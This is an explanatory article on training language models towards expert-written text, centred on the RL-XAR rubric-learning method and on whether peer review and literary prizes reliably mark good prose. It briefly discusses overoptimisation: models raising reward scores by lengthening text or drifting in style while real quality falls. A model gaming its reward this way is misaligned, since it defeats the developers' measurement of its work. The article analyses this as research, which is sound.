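# Expert-written text as a quality target for training language models

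## What it means to train a model towards expert text

In language model training, expert text is writing by people whose skill an institution has recognised, such as researchers who publish peer-reviewed papers, prize-winning novelists, and editors of encyclopedia articles that passed a quality review. Developers use this text to make their models write better. They identify it by an external sign, called its credential, such as peer review, a prize, an editorial grade or a count of reader votes. The texts they collect this way form the reference corpus. They often contrast it with a comparison text that they label as worse, such as random web pages or the model's own output. The quality target is whatever a training procedure moves the model's writing towards.

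Training a model towards expert text means finding good writing, measuring how far the model falls short of it, and training until the shortfall is gone. Whether this works depends on several separate claims, some about institutions and some about training, which are easier to distinguish once the basic methods are clear.

### How a language model learns to write

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

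Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large base model from Meta prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is good. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Autoresearch* that the training data therefore matter for prose quality. The data range from novice forum posts to expert writing, and a base model that starts from mediocre writing tends to continue with more of it.

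Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-word training on a smaller set of chosen texts, such as questions paired with careful answers. At each position, the update raises the probability of the word in the example, but it does not reward a different wording that would have served equally well.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert stresses that, unlike in fine-tuning, the signal applies to the response as a whole and the model also learns what to avoid. This works very well where a program can check the answer, and nobody has to write out a solution for the model to learn from. Developers sample several solutions to a maths problem, adjust the weights to favour the correct ones, and repeat, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over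 the same problems.

### Why good writing is hard to reward

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. One poem, in rhymed quatrains, is about a fish chasing a dream. The other is about a fish with three seconds of memory that finds every circuit of the bowl new. There is no answer key for deciding which is better. If the request also required every sentence to begin with the letter g, a few lines of code could check that, but a poem that met the requirement could still be bad.

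*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a spectrum of tasks that runs from mathematics and coding, through question-answering with looser answers, to creative writing, where no reference answer exists. Older automatic measures instead counted the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written version. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) points out that these counts miss coherence and originality, and a good story in different words would score badly.

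So developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two responses to the same request and choose one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. A common form, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each text x a score r(x) and sets the probability that a rater prefers text A to text B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. The score can then serve as a reward for text that no rater has seen.

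Collecting human choices is expensive. The reward model in *RLMR* (2025), a method for creative writing, needed 200,000 labelled samples, each with two responses and a human verdict. Lambert describes a six-week contract for about $500,000 as a smaller one. The data also become less useful as the model changes, because preferences help most when raters judge the output of the current model or a closely related one.

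Ratings of writing quality can depend on who gives them. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) describes writing quality as subjective and hard to assess without expertise. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 readers trained in university creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of short literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a prompted chatbot. On writing quality, the trained readers' odds of choosing the chatbot were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human, roughly an eightfold preference for the human. For the general readers the figure was 1.82, which favours the chatbot. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement,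 compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

A reward model fitted to the general readers' choices would have moved a chatbot towards the prose that the trained readers rejected. Li and colleagues call this a ceiling because a reward learned from non-experts cannot measure a quality that they do not recognise.

An LLM judge is a cheap alternative to human raters. It is a language model that compares or scores texts, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). But someone still has to show that the judge's judgments are sound, and *Rewarding Creativity* cites several findings that general-purpose models are unreliable and biased evaluators of creative work.

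### Three ways to use a reference corpus

Expert text can enter training at different points, and the mechanics differ enough to matter later.

Developers can use expert text to filter what a model reads. Before pretraining, they discard much of the text they have gathered from the web, some of it with a quality filter that scores documents by their similarity to a reference corpus and drops the low scorers. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that "high-quality" commonly means text that humans wrote and probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles. In one example from the survey, Wenzek and colleagues trained a small statistical model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted each paragraph of a web crawl. They treated paragraphs it predicted well as close to Wikipedia and those it predicted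 badly as low quality. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 did a similar job with a classifier that distinguished reference texts from raw web pages. A filter of this kind never scores the model's own writing and affects it only by changing the training data.

Developers can also use expert text as examples to imitate. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate ChatGPT model on the complete works of each of 30 prize-winning authors, then asked each model for excerpts of up to 450 words in its author's style. The prize serves as the evidence of expertise. The trained readers, who had firmly rejected the prompted chatbot's writing, leaned towards the fine-tuned models' excerpts on writing quality, with an odds ratio of 1.87. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal and suggests that fine-tuning may have removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and overly ornate language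 that experts had used to recognise machine prose.

The remaining use treats expert text as the preferred side of a comparison. *BridgeAlign* (2026), a method for writing in the humanities and social sciences, starts from a human-written document and an instruction that the document could answer. A model writes its own version. The method then labels the human document "chosen" and the model's version "rejected", on the working assumption that human texts are usually better than generated ones. It assigns these labels without a reader comparing the two texts, so in the formula above, A is always the human text and is always preferred.

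Researchers can train the writing model on pairs like these directly, or use the pairs to build a reward first. Li and colleagues build a reward from rubrics, which an automatic procedure revises until published papers, prize-winning fiction and highly graded Wikipedia articles outscore a model's attempts at the same passages. The revisions are meant to widen the human–model gap, which is the human text's score minus the model text's score for the same task under the same rubric. If a rubric gives the novelist 8 and the model 5, the gap is 3. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write better, with the aim of reducing the gap to zero.

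### What makes expert text attractive

Expert-written text is abundant, and referees, prize juries and Wikipedia reviewers have already judged much of it for their own purposes. A developer who downloads the text they selected benefits from years of skilled reading. Li and colleagues emphasize that their approach therefore needs no new annotations. This leaves aside copyright, which Chakrabarty and colleagues do consider.

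According to Lambert, developers collect preferences partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. With expert text, the good answers already exist. Stale data is also less of a problem, because when the model changes, its developers can generate new comparison text overnight, and nobody has to label it because the expert text is always treated as the better answer.

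The third attraction is that expert text may raise the limit on how well a model can learn to write. Lay judges, meaning readers without professional training in writing or in the subject, can reward only what they notice. A novelist's page may also contain qualities they miss, and a training method that could learn these from the text itself would no longer be limited by the raters.

### The argument, premise by premise

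Put together, the case for training towards expert text runs as follows.

1. Credentials pick out better writing. Texts that carry the credential are, on the whole, better written than texts that lack it.
2. The credentialed corpus is a fair sample of good writing. It does not stand for one narrow corner of the subjects, dialects, genres and people that good writing comes from.
3. What separates the corpus from the comparison text is quality, as opposed to length, topic, date or the verbal habits of one particular program.
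4. The target is stable: it holds under training pressure, over time, and above the model's own level.

Conclusion: closing the gap between the model's writing and the expert text improves the writing.

"Gap" means something different in each of the three uses. For a filter, it is the distance between a web page's score and the scores typical of the reference corpus. For imitation, it is the model's error in predicting the next word of an expert's page. For a comparison, it is the difference in reward.

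The premises are independent. If a prize went every year to an excellent historical novel and never to a comic one, premise 1 would hold, because the winners are better than most novels, but premise 2 would fail. Premise 3 alone could fail if a corpus of superb scientific papers were compared with a set of text messages. Even if the papers covered every style of good scientific prose, a model could close most of the distance by adding citations and lengthening its paragraphs.

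The uses also depend on the premises to different degrees. Training pressure is a smaller worry for a filter, because the web pages already exist and do not change in response to it. Imitation has no labelled comparison text, but the model's current habits take its place, since each update moves the model from what it would have written towards what the author wrote. A reward learned from comparisons needs all the premises, because the model keeps producing new text and is trained to make that text score well.

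### Three senses of "stable"

Premises 1 to 3 describe the corpus and the gap at the start of training. Premise 4 is about what happens afterwards, and the word "stable" in it covers three things.

A quality score is stable under training pressure if higher scores still go with better writing when a model is trained hard to raise them. The number of calls that call centre staff finish may be a sensible measure of their work until their pay depends on it, when some of them start hanging up on difficult customers. Language models have a similar problem called overoptimisation, in which the score rises while real quality falls. Lambert regards reinforcement learning from human feedback as prone to it because its reward is at best a stand-in for what people want.

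Stability over time means that text once considered expert is still a good model for writing now. A 1926 manual of business letters was a sound guide when it was published. Letters that follow it today would be correct and courteous but dated, even though the manual has not changed and no one has gamed it. Lambert notes a similar mismatch in reinforcement learning, where the theory assumes that the same behaviour always earns the same reward, but human preferences drift.

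Stability above the model's own level means that the target still gives a useful direction once the model writes about as well as the experts do. A runner can get faster by trying to catch up with a pacemaker who is ahead. Once the runner draws level, following the pacemaker no longer makes the runner any faster, even if the pacemaker is running as well as before.

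## A reward learned from papers, fiction and encyclopedia articles

In October 2026 Li and colleagues, at Meta and three American universities, put the whole argument into practice with Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), a method that learns rubrics from expert text. They think existing reinforcement learning could produce even superhuman prose, and that the obstacle is a reward that scores expert writing too low and "AI slop" (fluent but poor machine prose) too high.

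### Judges that prefer the model's version

Li and colleagues first tested how ordinary LLM judges treat expert writing. They took well-written computer-science papers, removed one section from each (the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion), and had two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, write the missing section at about the original length. The same two models then read the rest of the paper and both versions of the section, without being told which was the original, and picked the better-written one. They judged each pair twice, once in each order. The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

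Rubrics made the problem worse. GPT-5.6 wrote a general instruction for writing rubrics, which was used to produce a separate rubric for each paper. The model's section scored higher than the human one every time under these rubrics.

A model trained on either reward would learn to write more of what it already writes. This is a failure only if the human sections are better. Li and colleagues assume they are, but report no panel of readers who compared the two. A published introduction can be clumsy, and a model that has just read the rest of the paper might write a tidier one. The case against the judges therefore relies on studies in which people and models judged the same texts.

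In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated their results from the raw counts. All five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. The models' preference was weaker for abstracts of research papers, which come closest to Li and colleagues' task. They picked the machine-written abstracts about 61% of the time.

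In *LLM-REVal*, a study of peer review, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model write papers on the same keywords as 100 human submissions to a machine-learning conference. To save time, the model predicted its experimental results instead of running any experiments. A simulated panel of LLM reviewers still favoured the model's paper in 66% of same-keyword pairs and the human paper in 26%. Human reviewers did not share this preference. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the bias partly to style, and *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites recent results in which paraphrasing alone substantially changed LLM reviewers' scores.

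*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 stories by five recent models. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the machine stories higher on all 11 qualities it scored and gave every machine story full marks for originality. The 115 human raters scored the machine stories significantly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and the differences on the other nine could have been chance. The human stories were amateur work, so the results reveal little about expert prose, but the judge favored machine writing far more than people did.

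Żatuchin's analysis suggests that using a judge from a different developer would not help much. He measured how much each model favoured its own text beyond the preferences all five models shared, and found 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. This suggests that the models have similar preferences. They all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, though the counts he used are public. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small model from Google's Gemma family overrated its own medical answers by nearly 11 points, even when it marked them against a rubric. The bias was lower on criteria that are easier to verify.

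The preference for machine prose concerns how the text reads, not who wrote it, and it appears when the judge does not know the author. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 models judged literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, some of them under false labels. Both groups favoured passages attributed to a human, and the models did so more strongly.

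*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, gives some reason to think that better training could fix such a judge. On the paper's benchmark of writing quality, leading language models and reward models of early 2025 performed close to chance, while the paper's own reward models, trained on professional writers' edits, did better. RL-XAR is meant to make the same correction without new annotations.

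### Turning expert text into a rubric

The method runs as follows.

1. Take a piece of expert writing and split it into a context and a continuation. For a paper, the continuation is one section and the context is everything else.
2. Have a model write its own continuation from the same context.
3. Have a model read the context and write a rubric for judging continuations, following a general instruction that Li and colleagues call the meta-prompt. A judge then scores both continuations with that rubric.
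4. Have another model, the optimiser, revise the meta-prompt so that the human continuation scores further above the model's. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times and keep the best version.
5. Train the writing model by reinforcement learning on rubrics from the improved meta-prompt.
6. Go back to step 2 with the trained model as the rival, and stop when no revision can find a gap.

A rubric has four to six criteria. Each has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The judge gives each criterion a mark s from 0 to 10, and a short program computes

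score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) × L.

L lowers the score of a text that misses the target length. It equals 1 for a text between 88% and 115% of the target and falls to zero over the next 20%. A section of the right length with marks of 5, 7, 8 and 6, weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, scores 6.3. Li and colleagues added the length rule because models with no limit wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores.

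For each training example, the optimiser, Kimi-K2.6, receives the gap, the names and weights of the criteria, and the judge's one-line explanation of each score. It has no access to the papers or either version of the section, which keeps it from tailoring the rubric to particular passages. This also means the new criteria can come only from whatever the judge mentioned and from Kimi-K2.6's existing assumptions about good scientific writing.

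Li and colleagues tried the procedure on 13 papers, removing four sections from each. They used eight papers to revise the meta-prompt and five to check the result. Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the rival sections and the rubrics, and judged the results. On the five check papers, the human–model gap began at −4.2, turned positive at the fourth revision and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth. Some of that peak may be luck, since it is the best of seven rounds on 20 examples.

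Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections. Their average fell from 7.6 to 2.7 over the run, while the average for the human sections rose from 3.4 to only 5.0, which is half marks on a rubric meant to recognise expert writing.

The choice of papers is also odd, because an LLM judge picked the examples that were meant to correct LLM judges. Muse Spark 1.1 rated 400 papers for writing quality, and Li and colleagues took the 13 it rated highest rather than using peer review to choose them. This may be less circular than it sounds, because ranking human papers against one another is a different task from comparing them with machine text. The LLM reviewers in *LLM-REVal*, for example, agreed moderately well with human reviewers on human papers (a correlation of 0.50) but still overrated machine papers. Even so, nobody outside the system vouched for these 13 papers as especially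 well written.

### What the rubrics reward

In their first meta-prompt, Li and colleagues requested a rubric that named the concrete claims, methods and results a strong section must convey. The resulting rubrics were long checklists of the paper's content. A section that included a little of everything scored well on them, and Li and colleagues describe the result as a "mini-paper" inside each section. Human authors lost marks for what they had deliberately left out. Much of the 100% result came from these rubrics measuring coverage, which models are very good at.

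The revised meta-prompt reverses this. Its heaviest criterion, worth 35% to 40% of the score, is "scope discipline", which means a section contains nothing that belongs in another. An abstract should give the contribution and main findings without methods or exact figures, and related work should discuss only other people's work. A single breach should limit the score on this criterion to 5 out of 10 or less. Selective synthesis comes next, followed by concision and by precision on the few details the section needs. The meta-prompt also instructs the rubric writer to treat omission as a virtue and to prefer a generic sentence that belongs in the section over a specific one that doesn't.

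Many editors would broadly agree with the rules, but they are stricter than good practice. Many excellent computer science abstracts name a method and give a headline number, and *Aligning Autoresearch* names its training methods in its abstract, so it might lose marks under its own rubric. The meta-prompt's stated purpose is to tell human writing from model writing. A rule can serve that purpose well because it describes a habit of current models, whether or not breaking it makes a section worse.

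To check whether the learned rubrics track quality, Li and colleagues sorted human papers into low, medium and high writing quality and used the rubrics to compare each group with GPT-5.6. The human papers led by 0.37 points in the low group, 0.95 in the medium and 1.39 in the high. Li and colleagues argue that a rubric which tracks real quality should produce this pattern, and the steady rise does count in the rubrics' favour. But the only measure of paper quality they describe is Muse Spark's rating, so the result may show that one model's ratings agree with another's. Even the low group beat GPT-5.6, so if those papers really are poorly written, the rubrics partly detect human authorship rather than skill.

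### Training on papers

Li and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, for the reinforcement learning. They drew 561 computer-science papers from S2ORC, a large collection of research papers, and removed each of the four sections in turn, which gave about 2,240 writing tasks. The model wrote 16 versions for each task, and a much larger Qwen model scored them against the rubric.

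At this stage, the author's own section provides little more than the target length. The rubric comes from the context, and the judge marks the model's attempt without comparing it to the original. Anything the model learns about expert writing therefore comes through a few pages of instructions, which were revised using eight papers.

Li and colleagues learned three successive sets of rubrics. They trained on the first two and kept the third for testing. GPT-5.6 gave the final scores, so that the trained model was not graded by the same judge used in its training. They rescaled the scores so that human text gets 10, and a score above 10 means the judge rated the model's text higher than the human's.

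| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After one round, the model did much better on the rubrics it had trained on, much worse on the second set, and no better on the third. This suggests it had learned little besides the rubric. The second round reversed the drop on the second set and raised the score on the third by 1.2 points.

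The third set is the fairest test in the study. Li and colleagues did not train RL-XAR on it, and they built it to find the faults that remained after training, so if anything it disadvantages their model. RL-XAR ties there with Claude 5.5 Opus, a far more expensive kind of system, which is respectable for a 27-billion-parameter model. The claim that it beats every frontier model is weaker. Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score across the three sets, which gives RL-XAR 9.6 and Claude 5.5 Opus 9.4. Claude's 9.4 comes from the first rubrics, which only RL-XAR had been trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may still be biased towards their own model.

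### Fiction and Wikipedia

The fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, a free library of books whose copyright has expired. A model reads about 2,500 words of a novel, stopping mid-scene, and writes the next 300 in the same voice. To learn and test the rubrics, Li and colleagues chose novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, preferring less widely read titles and dropping any passage that a model could recite from memory. They used a separate set of 229 books for the reinforcement learning and don't mention prizes for those.

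The first rubrics for fiction slightly favored the novelists, with a gap of +0.16 that rose to +2.77 by about the third revision. One round of training then raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the next best model, Claude 5 Opus, at 6.8. This is the largest gain in the study, but it was measured on the same rubrics that the model trained on, and the experiment with papers showed that such a score can mean little after a single round. Li and colleagues report no separate set of fiction rubrics that was kept out of training.

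The 1,187 Wikipedia training examples came from articles with Featured or Good status, grades that volunteer editors award after a review. For each example, the model was given the article's title and a section heading and wrote the section at a set length. Even on the rubrics used in training, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 after one round, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 and Claude 5.5 Opus scored 8.2.

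### Why the strength of the judge matters

Li and colleagues attribute the weak Wikipedia result partly to the judge, which scores how well a text meets the rubric and so sets the reward. If the judge cannot distinguish an expert's paragraph from the model's, no wording of the rubric will train the model to write more like the expert.

They tested this by giving four judges the same rubrics and texts. The table shows the gap each judge found between the human texts and those by Muse Spark 1.1.

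| Judge | Papers | Fiction | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.65 | +4.52 | +2.64 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.76 | +2.77 | +1.07 |
| Qwen3.8 (the training judge) | +1.95 | +2.22 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.15 | −0.80 | −1.16 |

The weakest judge preferred the machine's fiction to the prize-winners' and the machine's encyclopedia sections to the Featured ones, so using it as a reward would have pushed the writer away from the expert text. It did as well as the other judges on papers. This is probably because the paper rubrics had become rules that are easy to check, such as whether an abstract contains exact figures, whereas recognizing a novelist's voice takes a more capable judge. That explanation would also reconcile the result with a report from Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, that checklist-style rubrics help smaller judges agree with human preferences.

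The training judge cannot fully explain the weaker result on Wikipedia. The gap in its scores was a bit under half the gap in GPT-5.6's scores on Wikipedia and about half on fiction, yet training went very well on fiction. Missing knowledge seems at least as plausible a cause. A paper or a novel comes with thousands of words of context, but writing an encyclopedia section from a heading requires already knowing the facts. A 27-billion-parameter model has learned fewer of them than GPT-5.6 has, and a rubric cannot supply them.

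The choice of optimiser also mattered. On average over three runs, Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found meta-prompts that favoured the human papers, while Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to find any.

### When the gap closes

RL-XAR stops when rubric learning can no longer separate the human text from the model's. Li and colleagues take this to mean that no detectable slop remains. But it can also happen because the judge is too weak to detect the remaining differences.

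One of their side experiments looks like the latter. They trained the rubric writer and the fiction writer together, against each other. The gap inside this loop collapsed, and the rubric writer could no longer distinguish the novelists' work from the model's. But GPT-5.6, scoring the resulting fiction with the earlier, fixed rubrics, gave the model 6.0 and the humans 10. The model's score was higher than the 2.8 it started with, but well below the 8.2 from ordinary RL-XAR.

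Rubric judges also miss features that simple code can count. Sentences in the Gutenberg passages averaged 17 words, while Qwen3.5-27B's averaged 13 before training and 27 after. Its passages had about five paragraphs before training and three and a half after, compared with seven in the originals. Semicolons were far too rare before training and 50% more common than in the originals after it. Li and colleagues combined 12 such features into one measure of similarity to the human text, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure fell from 0.68 to 0.61 during training, while the rubric score nearly tripled.

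To fix this, they multiplied the rubric reward by this measure. For each feature, the model gets full credit if its text falls within one standard deviation of the author's value for that passage, and the credit shrinks steadily as the distance grows to four. With the extra term, the average sentence fell to 20 words and the likeness rose to 0.71, while the rubric score stayed at exactly 8.2. Li and colleagues present this as good news, since the fix didn't lower the rubric score. It also shows that the judge, which was supposed to reward a faithful continuation of the author's style, gave the same score whether the sentences averaged 27 words or 20.

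### What human readers have compared

All the scores so far come from language models. Li and colleagues also ran two small studies in which they judged the text themselves. In the first, they read sections written for their own papers, without knowing which system had written which, and preferred RL-XAR to the untrained Qwen3.5-27B by 16 to 2. In the second, on fiction, they preferred RL-XAR by 19 to 1. They report no such study for Wikipedia.

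If readers had no real preference, a split as lopsided as 16 to 2 would turn up about once in 750 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The authors are well placed to judge an introduction to their own paper, though nothing suggests they have special expertise in fiction. But they had spent months deciding what counts as slop, and they say the baseline lost because it wrote mini-papers full of needless figures, which is the fault their rubrics target. Readers who know that fault so well could probably recognize the baseline without a label. Li and colleagues call both studies preliminary.

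The larger limitation is that Li and colleagues report no comparison in which people read RL-XAR's text against the human originals, or against text from Claude or GPT-5.6. Its margin over the untrained model is fairly convincing evidence that training helped, but it does not show how close the writing comes to the experts'. The scores of 9.6 out of 10 for papers and 8.2 for fiction come from one LLM judge, using rubrics learned from a few dozen examples.

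The missing comparison is quite feasible. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 28 expert judges read human and machine imitations of 50 acclaimed authors without knowing which were which. They preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time when the models were prompted, but preferred the machine writing 62% of the time after fine-tuning. In a similar test of RL-XAR, expert readers who had no part in writing the rubrics would compare its sections with the published ones.

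## Whether credentials track good writing, and whether experts agree

Premise 1 of the argument is that texts with a credential are, on the whole, better written than texts without one. But a credential can certify that a text's content is sound, that the work is important, or that the prose is good, and a text can easily have one of these qualities without the others. A correct proof can be trivial, and scientists have announced important discoveries in bad prose. Training on credentialed text to improve a model's writing therefore makes sense only if the institution that granted the credential selected for good prose, or for something that good prose tends to accompany.

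### What each credential certifies

Peer review looks mostly at soundness and importance. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked its 2021 reviewers to discuss a paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, and then give one overall rating. Of these, only clarity clearly concerns the writing, and it had no separate score. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, asked senior reviewers why two committees had reached opposite verdicts on the same paper. Nearly all the answers described borderline cases, disputes over the value of the contribution, or faults such as incorrect proofs that only one committee had spotted, and prose was not among the main reasons.

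Literary prizes come closer to measuring good writing, but their terms have often included other criteria. Alfred Nobel's will reserves the literature prize for work "in an ideal direction". In its early years, the Pulitzer Prize for novels was meant for the book that best presented the wholesome atmosphere of American life. Li and colleagues used these two prizes to choose their test novels, so their reference corpus for fiction partly reflects those terms. The Nobel Prize also honours an author, not a book, so a laureate's lesser-known novel, the kind they preferred, may never have won praise from a jury.

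Featured status on Wikipedia is the most direct of these credentials because its criteria require engaging, professional prose. They also require thorough coverage, good sources and neutrality.

### Whether better prose earns a better review

Good prose may sway referees even if nobody asks them to score it. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) tested this in *Writing Matters* with 30 draft papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed. Eighteen writing experts then rated the writing, and 30 economists rated the quality of the papers as economics. Each rater saw five original and five edited papers, never both versions of the same paper, and none knew about the editing.

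The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations higher than the unedited ones, or 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists rated the edited papers' overall quality 0.20 standard deviations higher, and put the chance that they would accept a paper for a conference at 67% on average if it was edited and 59% if it wasn't.

Better prose does help a paper earn the credential, but the result gives less support for inferring good prose from the credential. In an experiment that held the data, method and research question fixed, a large improvement in the writing improved the economists' verdict by about a third as much. Real submissions differ in all of these, and the differences can easily outweigh the effect of the writing.

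Most of the benefit came from editing the badly written papers. For the 15 papers that began poorly written, editing raised the writing experts' rating by 1.04 standard deviations and the economists' rating of the writing by 0.40. For the 15 that were already well written, neither group saw a clear overall improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether economists value excellent prose more than good prose, which is the comparison that matters if published papers are to serve as a standard.

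The economists typically spent under five minutes on a paper, which is closer to screening for a conference than to full refereeing. Two of the three authors work for the firm that did the editing. In an older study by Armstrong, which Feld and colleagues cite, management scholars instead thought less of papers with clearer conclusions. That study used only four papers, and Armstrong did the rewriting himself.

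### Two committees, one paper

A credential may also be too noisy to trust, whatever it certifies. NeurIPS has twice tested the consistency of its acceptance decisions by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and the second rejected about half of those the first accepted. With so few papers, the uncertainty is wide. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) estimates that a second committee would also accept 38% to 64% of accepted papers, compared with 25% if it chose at random.

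Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got nearly the same result. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if both had chosen at random, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

When one committee accepted a paper, the other also accepted it 49% of the time, more than twice the overall acceptance rate of 23%. When one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 15% of the time. Acceptance is therefore real but weak evidence of what a second set of reviewers would think.

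A large reference corpus can tolerate this sort of noise, because random errors average out over several hundred papers and premise 1 is only that credentialed texts are better on the whole. Random errors average out much less when a method learns its rubrics from eight papers, as RL-XAR did.

A stricter credential, such as using only the papers that the conference chose for a talk or a spotlight, would make the problem worse. One committee chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, and they agreed on three. About one match would be expected by chance.

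Some of this disagreement may be impossible to remove. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half the variance in the 2014 recommendations to subjective opinion. In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better. High scores also don't reliably identify the papers that other researchers go on to use. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that the 2014 scores correlated with later citations at 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.05 among accepted ones, though the accepted papers probably varied too little in quality for a strong correlation to appear.

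In *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci tested peer review using 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments. They replaced the names and institutions with invented ones and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it at least a year and a half earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method.

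Critics pointed out that Peters and Ceci had no control group of articles resubmitted under the original names, so their result cannot separate prejudice against unknown institutions from ordinary inconsistency in reviewing. The journals rejected about 80% of what they received, and random rejection at that rate would have turned down about seven of the nine papers. Nine papers is also a very small sample, and some critics objected to the deception. But under either explanation, journals accepted and later rejected almost the same prose, so the credential of publication did not depend on the writing alone.

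### Prize juries

Agreement is harder to measure for literary prizes, because a jury usually deliberates in private and issues one verdict, and no second jury judges the same books. The Pulitzer comes closest to having a second jury, because a small jury makes recommendations and a separate board decides. In 1974 all three fiction jurors recommended Thomas Pynchon's *Gravity's Rainbow*, but some board members found it unreadable, and the board gave no fiction prize that year. In 2012 the jury put forward three books and the board could not settle on any of them. The 2019 Booker judges chose two winners, against the prize's rules. These cases are anecdotes, and juries that agree attract less attention.

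*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites 1982 work by the psychologist Teresa Amabile as showing that expert readers agree closely when they rank prose and poetry. This can be consistent with findings that experts disagree, because agreement is easier when the works range from poor to good than when they have all been shortlisted. The NeurIPS committees also had difficulty picking out the best of the accepted papers.

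### Hume's true judges

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the philosopher David Hume accepted that beauty depends on how people respond to a work, but he thought it absurd to treat every response as equally good when people disagree. He defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

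Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to show that delicacy of taste is real. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an iron key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

No physical evidence can confirm the judges' verdict on a novel, so Hume relies on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London, long after fashion or friendship could explain his appeal.

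Critics have long objected that the account is circular, because it defines good writing as what true judges approve and true judges as the people who approve good writing. The philosopher Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that some of the judges' qualities don't depend on art. An outsider can find out whether someone is prejudiced or muddled without first settling which books are good. It is harder to defend practice and comparison this way, since practising only on bad novels doesn't make someone a good judge, and an outsider would have to know which novels are bad.

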